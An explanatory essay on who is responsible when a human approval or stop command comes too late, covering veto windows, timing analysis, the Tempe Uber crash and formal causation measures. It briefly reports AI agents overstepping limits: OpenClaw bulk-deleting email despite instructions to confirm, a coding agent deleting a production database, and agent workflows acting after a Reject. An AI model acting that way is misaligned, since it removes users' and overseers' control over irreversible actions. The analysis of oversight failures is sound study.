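# Who is responsible for an automated action when the final human click came too late

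## The late click and the meanings of responsibility

Automated systems pay invoices, trade shares, reject insurance claims and rewrite computer files. Many have a person whose job is to approve or stop an action, and regulators and employers treat that person as a safeguard. Sometimes, after a harmful action, the records show that the person responded with a late click. A late click is a human approval or stop command that comes too late to change whether the action happens. The term also covers signatures and typed orders.

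Someone then has to decide who is responsible, or judge whether an earlier decision about it was sound. The person who clicked is the obvious candidate because the record ends with their name, but other people set how long the system would wait, and others decided that one person could monitor it. To decide fairly, one has to know what the click could have done and what it means to call someone responsible.

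### Approval gates and veto windows

Phrases such as "human in the loop" cover very different arrangements. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, sort them by what would happen without the person. Some processes produce nothing until a person contributes, and Baum and Laux compare that person to a gate. Others run to the end by themselves, and the person can only prevent, change or override the result, like someone standing at a switch. An approval gate is therefore a step at which the system cannot act until a person approves. A veto window is a period in which a person may stop an action that otherwise goes ahead.

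An influential scale of automation, published by Raja Parasuraman and two colleagues in 2000, puts these arrangements at adjacent levels. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves; at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to object and then proceeds. Baum and Laux argue that the two levels differ in kind, although the scale presents the step between them as just another increase in machine authority. If the person is absent or slow to respond, the action waits at a gate but goes ahead in a veto window, as it would if they had consented.

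A working gate cannot produce a late approval, because the system waits for approval before acting. If an approval is timestamped after the action it was supposed to permit, the gate either failed or was described but never built. The presence of an approval button does not show which. *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (2026), an audit of agents (software that uses a language model to carry out tasks in several steps), found four public workflows on the automation platform n8n that performed the protected action after a person had pressed Reject. It also found that 7 of 300 approvals remained unfinished. An investigator therefore needs records of both what the person pressed and what the software executed.

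An approval step may protect nobody, even if the action cannot proceed without it. Someone who must click "approve" on every decision and does so without judgement is necessary to the process, but is not an overseer under Baum and Laux's definition, which requires an overseer to be prepared for the task and in a position to monitor and intervene.

Oversight also differs in when it happens. During the action, a person watches and can step in before the particular result takes effect. A morning check of payments held overnight still counts as oversight during the action, because the payments have not yet gone through. After the action, a person reads logs or audits a week's decisions and changes how the system will behave next time, but cannot change the decision already made. Before the action, a person sets the limits within which the system may act. Baum and Laux give the example of emergency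 braking in an automated car. No driver can correct it as it happens, but someone can adjust its sensitivity beforehand.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) applies the same idea to computer security, where a defence may have to cut off a machine that is leaking data faster than anyone can ask permission. An accountable person decides in advance which actions the software may take without approval, and allows only those that the organisation can reverse in a tolerable time. The software must wait for approval before taking any other action, and may not take it at all if the action cannot wait. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) expects oversight before or after the action, rather than during it, to become increasingly common as systems act more on their own. People who set limits beforehand or read logs afterwards don't click anything at the time of the harmful action,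 so an inquiry that starts from the clicks will tend to miss them.

### An invented payment case

The running example is an invented case. A firm uses software that sends payments in batches. The software queues a faulty batch worth 2.4 million euros, and the following happens.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The software queues the faulty batch |
| 3 s | An alert appears on the duty officer's screen |
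| 8 s | The batch leaves, because no hold is in force |
| 11 s | The duty officer presses Hold |

A hold command takes 0.5 s to work, which leaves 4.5 s between the alert and the last useful press. In earlier trials, the fastest response took 6 s and the median was 9 s. A vendor built this window into the system. The head of payments proposed using the system, and a five-member risk committee that had read the trial results approved it unanimously. An operations manager gave one officer three queues to watch.

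This is a veto window, because the money would have left at the same second if the officer had been out of the room. The times are also realistic. Information Age, a magazine of the Australian Computer Society, reported in 2026 that the software company PocketOS, according to its founder, had its production database and backups deleted by an AI coding agent in nine seconds.

The people in this case fill roles that recur in most others. The operator is the person whose click was the last human step, here the duty officer. Designers, here the vendor, build the system and set its warnings, time limits and defaults. Authorisers accept the risk and allow the system's use. The committee members did so by vote, and the head of payments, who asked them to, can be grouped with them. The deployer, here the operations manager, puts the system into use and sets staffing, workload and configuration. Supervisors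 must monitor how the system and its operators perform, and have the power to change or stop the system. Nobody is identified as a supervisor in the facts above, so an investigator would have to find out whether anyone held that role.

Operators and supervisors are easy to confuse because both "oversee". *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight, which can halt or correct a single output, from systemic oversight, which follows behaviour over many cases and can redesign the task or retrain the system. An officer with a Hold button can halt an output but may have no power to change the task or the system. Gaube and colleagues treat these as functions, and one person can fill several. A programmer who installs a coding agent for private use may be authoriser, deployer and operator at once. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell,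 Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes this combination of roles as part of the problem, because users must check every step the agent takes while pursuing their own goal.

The law defines these roles differently. Under the European Union's AI Act, as Baum and Laux summarise it, a provider develops a system, or has it developed, and brings it to market or into service, while a deployer uses it under its own authority. The deployer in that sense is usually the whole firm, which would include the committee and the duty officer as well as the operations manager. Here, "deployer" has the narrower meaning unless the Act is under discussion.

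### Three kinds of late click

The officer's press at 11 s is a late stop, meaning a stop command given after the point of no return, the last moment at which a command could still have prevented the outcome. A real example comes from Citigroup's London trading desk. The FCA, Britain's financial regulator, fined the firm about £27.8 million. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), a trader who meant to sell $58 million of shares typed the amount into the wrong field and created a basket worth $444 billion. The firm's controls blocked much of it, but $189 billion went to an algorithm that was to sell it in pieces over the day. The trader placed the order at 08:56 and cancelled it at 09:10, by which time the algorithm had sold $1.4 billion.

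The cancellation came too late for the 1.4 billion already sold, but in time for everything still unsold. Each piece could be cancelled only until it was sold. Lateness is therefore always relative to a particular outcome, and the claim that "the trader reacted too late" is incomplete unless it specifies which outcome the trader was too late to prevent.

A stop command can also fail when the first control a person tries does not work, and reaching one that does adds to the delay. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, watched the AI assistant OpenClaw delete her email in bulk, although she had told it to confirm before acting. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that her orders from her phone did not stop it, and she had to run to the computer.

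In other records, the approval comes after the action. Prince George's County Office of Audits and Investigations' *Purchasing Card Program Performance Audit* (2025) examined 404 card purchases by employees of the Maryland county, whose rules required written approval before a purchase. In 149 cases, or 37%, the approval was dated after the purchase, and another 80 purchases lacked the required signatures. The auditors chose the sample by judgement, so the percentages can't be applied to all the county's purchases. They do show how ordinary late approval is even when no fast machine is involved, because the card worked whether or not anyone had signed. A late signature may still be useful, for example in catching a bad purchase and getting the money back, but it does not work as permission.

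A harder case is a click that comes before the action but too quickly for any review to have taken place. The click is technically on time, and the action would not have happened without it. But the person never made the judgement that the click was supposed to express, so a record that shows only the click gives the same false impression as a backdated signature.

ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had denied over 300,000 payment requests in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. An algorithm flagged claims in which the test did not match the diagnosis, and the doctors signed the denials in batches without opening the patient's file. One former doctor said that signing fifty took ten seconds. Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete", disputed that its doctors rejected claims without examining them, and said the reviews did not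 deny anyone care because they came after treatment. A federal court in California let a class action over the system go ahead in March 2025, according to NFP's *Court Allows Lawsuit Over AI Use in Benefit Denials to Proceed* (2025). Some laws give little or no weight to this kind of human sign-off.

The Citigroup trader also made such a click, a few minutes before the late stop. A pop-up listed 711 warnings, but only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling. The FCA gives 08:56 as the time of both the pop-up and the order, so the trader can have spent no more than a minute on the warnings before overriding every one that the system allowed traders to override.

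With coding agents, the cause is more often habit than lack of time. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, described clicking through familiar permission prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts, but this proves little by itself, since most of the commands are probably harmless. Anthropic's experiment is better evidence. Each of 1,053 paid testers met one plainly dangerous command among the ordinary ones, and 143 of them (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. The testers may have been careless because they were working in a mock environment with nothing of their own at stake, though they also knew that someone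 was evaluating them. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, and Anthropic has since replaced approval prompts with this check by default for most individual users and teams.

A person may click without reviewing because they had no time, or because they had time and did not use it. The log entry may look identical in both cases, but the person may not deserve the same blame.

### Five meanings of "responsible"

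"The officer was responsible" can be true in one sense and false in another. In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023), Porter, Ryan and colleagues start from the work of the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart and distinguish causal responsibility, role responsibility, legal liability and moral responsibility. They exclude AI systems from the last two because software, though it can be a cause and have tasks, is not a legal person or, in their view, a moral agent. For late clicks, it helps to divide moral responsibility into deserving blame and owing an explanation.

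Causal responsibility means having contributed to the outcome. Porter and colleagues suggest a test from legal theory, under which something is a cause if it was a necessary member of a set of conditions that together were enough to produce the result. It need not be the only cause or the most important one. Suppose an electrician makes a careful repair in another part of the building, and the repair causes a flicker in the current that delays an alert by a few seconds. The electrician has contributed to the loss, but had no duties towards the payments and could not have known the repair would affect them, so nobody would ask the electrician for compensation or an apology.

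Role responsibility consists of the duties a person or body has because of their position. The duty officer has this responsibility in full even on a night when every payment is correct and there is no harm that anyone has caused or must pay for or explain.

Blameworthiness means deserving moral criticism for what one did or failed to do. A visitor might see an alarm flashing at an empty desk, believe that people are about to lose money, and walk on because the sight is amusing. Even if the alarm was only a test, and the visitor caused no loss, held no post, owes no damages and has no victims to face, the visitor still behaved badly. For someone to be blameworthy for an outcome, Porter and colleagues require that the person was a cause of it, could in practice have chosen otherwise, could reasonably have foreseen the consequences, and fell short of a moral duty or an expected standard of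 care.

To be liable is to be legally bound to pay compensation or bear a penalty. A bank that has guaranteed a customer's debts may have to pay for a loss it had no part in. Porter and colleagues count causation among the necessary conditions of liability. That is right for negligence, the most common ground for such claims in common-law countries. But they also describe vicarious liability, under which an employer pays for an employee's wrong and need not have caused the harm.

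Answerability means owing an explanation to those affected, whether or not one is to blame. A chief executive who joins the firm a week after the payment owes its clients an account of what happened. She owes it even though she had no duties there when the payment was made, did nothing wrong and will pay nothing herself. Porter and colleagues argue more narrowly that it is reasonable to ask people for their reasons when an outcome came from their voluntary act. On that basis, the committee members owe reasons for their vote even if it turns out to have been sensible.

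Responsibility in one of these senses can help to establish responsibility in another, but it is not enough by itself. A duty to press Hold does not make the officer blameworthy for the loss unless the other conditions are also met, and a causal contribution alone does not make anyone liable. People often infer one from another anyway. Porter and colleagues mention guidance from NHS England, the body that runs the English health service, which advises investigators of patient-safety incidents to avoid the word "cause" because it suggests blame and liability. They think this worry is overstated as long as one remembers that causation is only a first condition. Avoiding the word also makes investigation harder, because an investigator who cannot say that a five-second window helped to cause the loss has no good way to ask who chose five seconds.

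## Establishing from the records that the click came too late

To test whether a click could have changed the outcome, an investigator can compare the time available with the time required. The available time runs from the first usable warning to the point of no return. The required time is how long a person needs to notice the warning, understand it, decide and act, plus any delay before the command takes effect. If the required time is longer, nothing the person did after the warning could have prevented the outcome.

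### Comparing available time with required time

Before measuring either, the investigator has to convert every timestamp to one clock. In the payment case, the software's server recorded the batch, the duty officer's workstation recorded the press, and the bank recorded the money's arrival, each by its own clock. If the workstation's clock ran 4 s slow, the press would be logged at 7 s instead of 11 s, and the officer would seem to have pressed in time. To find such an error, the investigator compares the timestamps of an event that appears in both the workstation's and the server's logs, such as the officer's login. A second shared event some hours later shows whether the gap is growing. Some uncertainty will remain, but it matters only if it is large compared with the margin. The officer pressed 3.5 s after the last useful moment, so the press would still be too late if the timing were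 off by half a second.

The investigator also has to know which event a timestamp marks. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected records from 364 drivers on ordinary roads, in cars that steer and control their speed while the driver supervises. They reviewed 6,206 takeovers that happened while the car was keeping to a lane or following another car. In 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver began to act before the log showed the system switching off. The median lead was 0.08 s, which is too short to matter for a payment but can reverse the apparent order of events in a car crash.

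The investigator finds the point of no return by working backwards from the event that nobody could undo. The batch left at 8 s and a hold takes 0.5 s to work, so the last click that could have stopped it was at 7.5 s. This assumes that the loss became final when the batch left. If the receiving bank would have returned the money on request within an hour, the investigator would also have to ask why nobody called the bank.

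The first usable warning is the earliest sign that the operator could have perceived and understood, given their task and what was in front of them. For the duty officer, this was the alert at 3 s, because nothing on the screen before then distinguished the faulty batch from the others. If the screen had shown the batch's total from 0 s, and the officer's job had included checking totals, the available time would have started at 0 s and been 7.5 s.

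The duty officer had 4.5 s to respond and clicked 8 s after the alert. That was faster than the trial median of 9 s, but even the fastest person in the trials, at 6 s, would have been 1.5 s late. The half-second delay should be counted only once. Here it has already moved the point of no return from 8 s to 7.5 s, so the 6 s covers only the person's response. Adding the delay to the response time instead would give 5 s available and 6.5 s required, which is the same 1.5 s shortfall.

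The investigator should also ask how closely the trials resembled the job. People in a trial usually know that an alert is coming, and they may be watching one queue, while the duty officer had three. The trial times are therefore more likely to understate the time the officer needed than to overstate it. That strengthens the conclusion here, but it would weaken any claim that the officer had barely enough time.

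### Why an average is not enough

When even the fastest response is too slow, the investigator needs no further statistics, but many cases are closer. Suppose that ten people, tested once each, took 6, 7, 8, 8, 9, 9, 10, 12, 15 and 26 s. The median is 9 s and the mean is 11 s. If 11.5 s had been available, three of the ten would have been late, even though that is longer than both the median and the mean. With only 8.5 s, four would still have succeeded. The useful figure is the share of comparable people whose required time fits within the available time, which has to be calculated from the whole distribution.

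That share still doesn't show what a particular operator could have done. If seven people in ten would have pressed in time, a late press is some evidence that the operator was slow, but the other three would have been late even while doing the job properly.

Researchers have extensively measured how quickly drivers take back control from automated cars. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. They measured take-over time from the request to take over, or from the hazard if there was no request, to the driver's first intervention. The 520 average times, for different groups and conditions, ranged from 0.69 s to 19.79 s, with a mean of 2.72 s and a standard deviation of 1.45 s. This standard deviation understates the differences between individual drivers because it describes differences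 between group averages.

Zhang and colleagues note that the risk of collision depends on unusually slow responses rather than on the mean. They add that the reported means left out drivers who did not react at all, which makes people look faster than they are. Conditions also made a large difference. Drivers holding a device took 1.33 s longer on average, and drivers facing a second takeover were 1 s faster than they had been at the first. An operator who meets a real emergency once in a career resembles the first-time driver, so times from repeated trials will underestimate how long that operator takes to respond.

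Takeover times can vary widely between drivers. In *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers who had been either monitoring the system or reading a newspaper to resume control in non-urgent situations. The University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) gives their range as 1.9 to 25.7 s and reports the researchers' advice that designers should consider the range as well as the average. In a smaller experiment, *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders in SAE Level 3* (2026), nine drivers who heard only a sound took a mean of 3.78 s, with a standard deviation of 2.68 s and a median of 2.76 s. Nine people are too few to establish a typical time, but the gap between mean and median shows how a few slow responses can raise an average.

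The longest take-over times partly reflect choice. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers given more time to take over took 1.35 s longer on average than drivers given less. The driver who took 25.7 s was under no pressure, so that figure does not show that anyone needs that long in an emergency. The evidence on urgency is mixed, however. *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, associates urgent requests with 36.7% longer take-over times, whereas Zhang and colleagues associate urgency with shorter ones. An investigator therefore should not assume that greater danger would have made the operator faster.

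Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) reviewed 100 articles in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* and found that times from real cars can differ substantially from times in simulators. For 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, they calculated a mean of 1.14 s, less than half the figure from Zhang and colleagues' mostly simulated studies. They also found that response times typically have a long tail of slow responses, so a time limit based on the mean will be too short for slower drivers.

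A payments officer has to read an alert and judge a transaction, so the time they need can't be taken from these numbers. The shape of the distribution still applies, and so does the need to measure people doing the actual task. A designer's assumption is no substitute for that measurement, as Boeing's assumptions about how fast 737 MAX pilots would respond later showed.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an operator behind the wheel to monitor it and intervene in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the American agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the following sequence from the car's data and video in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental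 Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Time relative to impact | Event |
|---|---|
| About 6 s before | The operator looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 s before | Radar detects the pedestrian, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 3.9 s before | The car leaves a curve, and the pedestrian has just entered the lane beside the car's |
| 1.2 s before | The software identifies an emergency and suppresses braking for one second |
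| About 1 s before | The operator looks back at the road |
| 0.2 s before | The suppression ends and an alert sounds |
| 0.02 s before | The operator begins to steer left |
| Impact | The car hits the pedestrian at 39 mph |
| 0.7 s after | The operator brakes |

In the seconds after the first detection, the software kept reclassifying the pedestrian as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. With each change it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not predict that she would cross the car's path. It predicted this only 1.2 s before impact, when avoiding her would have taken harder braking than Uber allowed the software to use. Uber had programmed a one-second pause for such emergencies because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. During the pause the software could check the hazard, or the operator could take over, but the operator got no alert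 that the pause had begun. When it ended, the software planned only a gradual slowdown, because Uber had designed it to brake hard only if that would avoid a collision altogether.

Nobody could have done anything useful in the 0.2 s after the alert. If the alert had been the first usable warning, the operator would have been in the same position as the payments officer. But her job was to watch the road, and the pedestrian was visible well before the alert.

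The NTSB therefore asked what an attentive operator could have done. Drivers in a curve do not usually look beyond their own lane, so it allowed that such an operator might not have noticed the pedestrian until the car reached the straight, 3.9 s before impact. It calculated that the car would have stopped short of her if the operator had braked fully within 1.9 s of that moment, or within 3.5 s of the radar detection. An attentive operator would thus have had 2 to 4 s to detect the pedestrian and begin to respond, which the NTSB concluded would probably have been enough to avoid the crash or lessen the impact.

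The NTSB's limits put the last moment at which braking could have prevented the impact about 2 s before it, which is probably too early. They match the 2.1 s that the car needed to stop, but a braking car takes longer than an unbraked one to cover the same distance. At 44 mph, with the braking force that the police had measured, the car would have stopped in about 21 metres. Without braking, it would have covered that distance in about 1.1 s, so an operator who braked fully that long before impact could still have stopped in time. The operator therefore had 2.8 s after the end of the curve to start braking, instead of 1.9 s.

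The difference matters because a driver who took 2.25 s, Zhang and colleagues' average for urgent situations, would have missed the NTSB's stricter limit but met the later one. Uber also told its operators to keep their hands over the wheel and a foot over the brake, which should have made them faster than many drivers in the simulators. A simulation by Volvo, which built the car, also supports the later limit. Volvo's emergency braking, which Uber had disabled during automated driving, would have started 1.4 s before impact. The braking would have avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, because slowing the car gave her time to get out of its path.

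On either calculation, the operator looked up too late to stop the car. Even a response in 0.69 s, the fastest group average in Zhang and colleagues' review, would have begun only 0.3 s before impact. Her steering made no difference, but she had a chance to prevent the crash earlier, while the pedestrian was in view and she was looking down. The payments officer also acted too late, but had no such chance after the warning. A log containing only the alert and the final command would make the two cases look alike. To find out whether an operator could have prevented the outcome, an investigator has to examine the whole period from the first usable warning, including what the operator was doing before any alert.

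The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was that the operator failed to monitor the road and the automated system because she was distracted by her phone throughout the trip. It found that Uber contributed by inadequately assessing safety risks, overseeing its operators ineffectively and not taking adequate measures against automation complacency, the tendency to monitor a system less closely when it seldom fails. It attributed these failings to Uber's inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors it listed were that the pedestrian crossed away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and that the Arizona Department of Transportation did not oversee testing sufficiently. These findings do not settle who was legally at fault, because the NTSB does not assign blame or liability. Federal law also bars its accident reports from being used as evidence in civil actions for damages.

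Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter within two weeks of the crash, on undisclosed terms. In March 2019 an Arizona county prosecutor found no basis for holding the company criminally liable. A grand jury charged the operator with negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Because there was no trial, no jury decided whether an attentive operator would have stopped the car in time.

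### How the timing evidence can mislead

People who know how an event ended tend to overestimate how obvious the danger was beforehand. Four days after the Tempe crash, police drove the same car towards an officer standing with a bicycle near the crash site, to find out how far away a driver could see her. The driver reported seeing her from 637 feet, but he knew she would be there and was driving at 5 mph. The test shows that the lighting did not hide a pedestrian, but not when an unprepared driver at 44 mph would have noticed one. The NTSB allowed for where drivers look in a curve, so it did not treat the longest possible sighting distance as the expected one.

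The same distortion affects office work. An investigator who opens the log of the payment case goes straight to the alert that mattered, but the duty officer saw it among everything else on three screens. A fairer test would be to show the screens, with ordinary alerts mixed in, to trained people who don't know which alert is faulty, and time their responses.

Video can mislead in the opposite direction. In the recordings from the Tempe car, the pedestrian becomes visible only about 2 s before impact, but NTSB investigators who visited the site at the same hour found visibility considerably better than the fleet camera's video suggested. Anyone who timed the first usable warning from the video alone would have underestimated how long the operator had to react and might have excused her altogether.

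The people who hold the logs also often have an interest in what they show. Uber supplied the data on what its own system had detected and done. The NTSB compared the record of the car's movements with data from Volvo's separate control modules, and the two agreed. That comparison could confirm the car's speed but not how Uber's software had classified the pedestrian. A slight communication delay also made it unclear whether the planned slowdown had started before the operator took the wheel.

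The operator's account also needed checking. She told investigators that her personal phone had been in her purse and that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data showed no interaction in that period. Records that the police obtained from the streaming companies showed her account playing a television programme throughout the trip. Those records were especially strong evidence because neither she nor Uber had produced them. In the payment case, the bank's record of when the batch arrived could provide similar independent evidence, since the vendor keeps the other logs and would benefit if they showed an earlier alert or a later departure. The investigator should obtain copies of the original files before anyone summarises or overwrites them.

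An error of a second or two in the starting point can reverse the result. Suppose the payment software sent the alert at 1 s, but it did not appear on the officer's screen until 3 s. Someone who counted from 1 s would conclude that the officer had 6.5 s, enough time for the fastest person in the trials to stop the batch. The officer would then seem to have been too slow, despite having had too little time to act. In Tempe, the software registered an object 5.6 s before impact but did not pass this on to the operator. That time matters to her case only because she could have seen the pedestrian herself around then.

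Automated systems can also hand back control with hardly any time left. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes tests in which two real cars drifted out of their lanes. One signaled the driver to take over an average of 0.56 s before it left the lane, and the other 0.47 s before. Both intervals are shorter than the fastest group average in Zhang and colleagues' review. If either car had then crashed, its log might have correctly recorded that a person was in control at the time.

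The Tempe log could support the same misleading statement, because the operator's steering switched off the automated system about 35 centimetres before impact. Even a driver who takes over earlier does not remove the danger at once. Among 2,031 takeovers in which the car was still closing on the one ahead, Wang and Zhou found that 78.5% came closer to a collision in the five seconds after the system switched off than in the five seconds before. They measured closeness by the time left until the cars would meet at their current speeds. When the driver braked, the average of that measure was lowest about 1.2 s after the switch to manual control. Knowing who was in control at impact therefore helps very little in establishing who could have prevented it. An investigator should count from the takeover request, or from an earlier sign that the driver could have seen, and allow for the time that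 braking takes to work.

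## Tracing the outcome back to the decisions that caused it

In the payment case, the timing shows that the duty officer could not have stopped the batch after the alert, so the investigator has to find out which earlier decisions the loss depended on. First impressions are unreliable here because people tend to single out a human who acted alongside a machine. In one experiment in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants judged a person to be more of a cause and more to blame than an AI, whether the AI had told the person to hack bank accounts for money or the person had told the AI to do it.

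### The but-for test

Under the but-for test, which courts often use in injury claims, an act is a cause of a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. The head of payments' proposal is a cause if nobody else would have made it. The vendor's window is also a cause, but only when compared with a window at least 3.5 s longer, because the officer pressed 3.5 s too late. An investigator who calls the window a cause therefore has to say which longer window they mean and why the vendor might have chosen it.

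The firm would almost certainly have lost the money even if the officer had been watching one queue instead of three, because even the fastest person in the trials would have been too late. The operations manager may still have been wrong to staff the queues this way, but that decision did not cause the loss.

The but-for test gives the wrong answer when several causes would each have been enough, which philosophers call overdetermination. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) gives the example of a forest fire started by both lightning and an arsonist's match. Either would have burned the forest, so neither is a but-for cause. The committee's vote raises a similar problem. Five members voted for the system when three votes were enough. If any one of them had voted no, the system would still have passed by 4 to 1. Under the test, no member's vote caused the approval, even though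 the votes together produced it.

The test also fails when one cause produces an outcome before another cause can, which is called pre-emption. If the firm had an overnight job that would have paid the same faulty batch at midnight if it was still unpaid, the firm would have lost the money even without the release at 8 s. Under the test, the release is then not a cause of the loss, even though it moved the money.

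Porter and colleagues recommend a test under which a cause is a necessary member of a set of conditions that were together enough. The test works well for the vote, because any three yes votes were enough and each was necessary to its set of three. Pre-emption is harder for it to handle. In a case Halpern discusses, Claire poisons Pamela's tea and Pamela drinks it, but David shoots her dead before the poison works. Poisoning the tea and drinking it seem enough for a death, so Claire's act appears to qualify as a cause, though David killed Pamela. Richard Wright, the legal scholar who developed the test, answers that the poison is a cause only if Pamela was alive when it took effect. Halpern objects that the test does not define "enough" in a way that would make this condition part of the set.

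### Halpern and Pearl's definition

The computer scientists Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition meant to handle both problems. It starts with a model, which is a list of things that could have been different and a set of rules for how each depends on the others. A simple model of the payment case contains the five votes, the time of the officer's press and the loss. Its one rule is that the loss occurs if at least three members vote yes and the press comes after 7.5 s. Everything else, including the batch's departure at 8 s, is background and cannot be a cause.

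An event is then a cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. The event and the outcome both happened.
2. One can change or fix other facts in the model so that the outcome depends on the event. With the event in place the outcome must still occur, even if one also restores any of the steps between them to what actually happened.
3. The event includes nothing superfluous. Voting yes while sneezing is not a cause if voting yes is enough.

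In the committee's case, if two of the other members had voted no, the result would have been 3 to 2, and a no vote from the member in question would have meant the system was rejected. Each yes vote is therefore a cause.

The second half of condition 2 rules out the overnight job as a cause. If one cancels the release at 8 s, the loss depends on the job, but the job actually sent no money, and restoring that fact removes the loss. The release meets the condition because the loss depends on it once one cancels the job. This works only if the model records which process sent the money. Halpern compares it to a murder trial in which the side where the bullet entered shows who fired it. Here, the bank's record of the transfer would show which process sent the money.

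Researchers still disagree about the details. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) finds an anomaly in how the definition separates its two problem cases, and *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) lists several later refinements. Halpern's revision, in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015), lets one hold other facts at their actual values but not change them. Under this revision, no single vote in a 5–0 decision is a cause, but any three together are. The paper shows that every version counts but-for causes as causes, and Halpern concedes that he knows no convincing way to prove one version right.

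### Scoring the votes and the late press

On the original definition, a member who voted in a 5–0 majority is as much a cause as one who voted in a 3–2 majority. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, add a degree of responsibility to tell them apart. It is 0 for anything that is not a cause, and otherwise

1 / (k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before this event makes the difference. In an election won 11–0, five other voters must switch before any one vote is decisive, so each voter scores 1/6. If the result is 6–5, each of the six winning voters scores 1.

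Each committee member scores 1/3, because two colleagues would have had to vote no before that member's vote could decide the outcome. If the vote had been 3–2, the three in favour would each have scored 1 and the two against would have scored 0.

The officer's score depends on which press times are possible in the model. The alert appeared at 3 s and nobody in the trials responded in under 6 s, so the earliest press the evidence supports is at 9 s.

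| Press times the model allows | Departure of the batch | Officer's score |
|---|---|---|
| Any time | Fixed at 8 s | 1 |
| 9 s or later | Fixed at 8 s | 0 |
| 9 s or later | May be later | 1/2 |

If the model allows any press time, a press at 5 s would have stopped the batch with no other change, so the officer scores 1, three times as much as a committee member. If the model allows only presses that a person could achieve, none of them prevents the loss and the officer scores 0. The log and the formula are the same in both cases, so whoever chose the range of press times decided the verdict.

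In the last row, the model also allows the batch to leave at 10 s, which is a less visible choice. With that departure time, a press at 9 s would have stopped the batch and the actual press at 11 s would not, so the officer's timing matters after one other change. The resulting degree of responsibility, 1/2, reflects that the officer was slower than the fastest person in the trials, which would have mattered in a better system. It does not measure how far the officer could have prevented this loss. Under Halpern's revised definition, the press is not a cause even in this model, because the batch's departure has to stay at 8 s unless one is testing the window itself.

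Chockler and Halpern anticipated part of this problem by letting the modeller exclude unreasonable settings, such as one in which a boy whose throws never miss throws a rock and misses. *Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2011) also notes that an event can be a cause in one model and not in another. An investigator who reports a score should therefore report which alternatives the model allowed and the evidence for each. If a vendor's expert gives the officer a score of 1, the investigator should first check whether the model includes a press that no human has ever made.

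### Measuring the human share over many decisions

A firm may also want to know whether its officers contribute anything over a whole year. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, define the human share as

Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y₁ … Yₘ, Yₐ, Yₛ) / H(Z)

Z is the action finally carried out. Y₁ to Yₘ are the data the automation collected, Yₐ is its analysis and Yₛ is the action it selected. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, which for Z alone is −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z). The top line is the remaining uncertainty about the action, given everything the automation did. A result of 0 means the automation completely determined the action, and 1 means the action was independent of the automation.

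Suppose the software recommends holding half of all batches and releasing the rest, and an officer with plenty of time makes the final choice. The officer follows nine in ten recommendations of each kind. Without knowing the recommendation, we would consider either action equally likely, so the uncertainty about the action, H(Z), is 1 bit. Knowing the recommendation reduces that uncertainty to 0.47 bits, so the human share is 47%. If the officer followed 99 in 100 recommendations of each kind, the share would be 8%.

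This measure differs from a causal score when people click without reviewing. A reviewer who signs whatever the software recommends has a human share of 0, even if each signature is a but-for cause of a denial.

Douer and Meyer leave time out of their model, so the measure needs care when clicks are late. They point out that an operator who must approve each action and one who may only veto it can have the same share. To capture lateness, an investigator would have to use what happened to each batch instead of what the officer chose. If the software holds some batches and sends others, and no press arrives in time, the human share is 0. If the software sends every batch, both entropies are 0 and the ratio is undefined.

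In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) tested the predictions on students who played factory inspectors. The students judged whether a rectangle came from a longer or a shorter group, and a system advised them with a red or green light. The first experiment had 60 participants and varied how well the person and the system could tell the groups apart. The second had 30 participants, who all did the harder version of the task, and varied how readily the system showed red.

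| Person | System | Predicted human share | Measured human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less accurate | Less accurate | 69% | 77% |
| Less accurate | Accurate | 12% | 46% |
| Accurate | Less accurate | 87% | 85% |
| Accurate | Accurate | 47% | 60% |
| Less accurate | Accurate (second experiment) | 12% | 43% |
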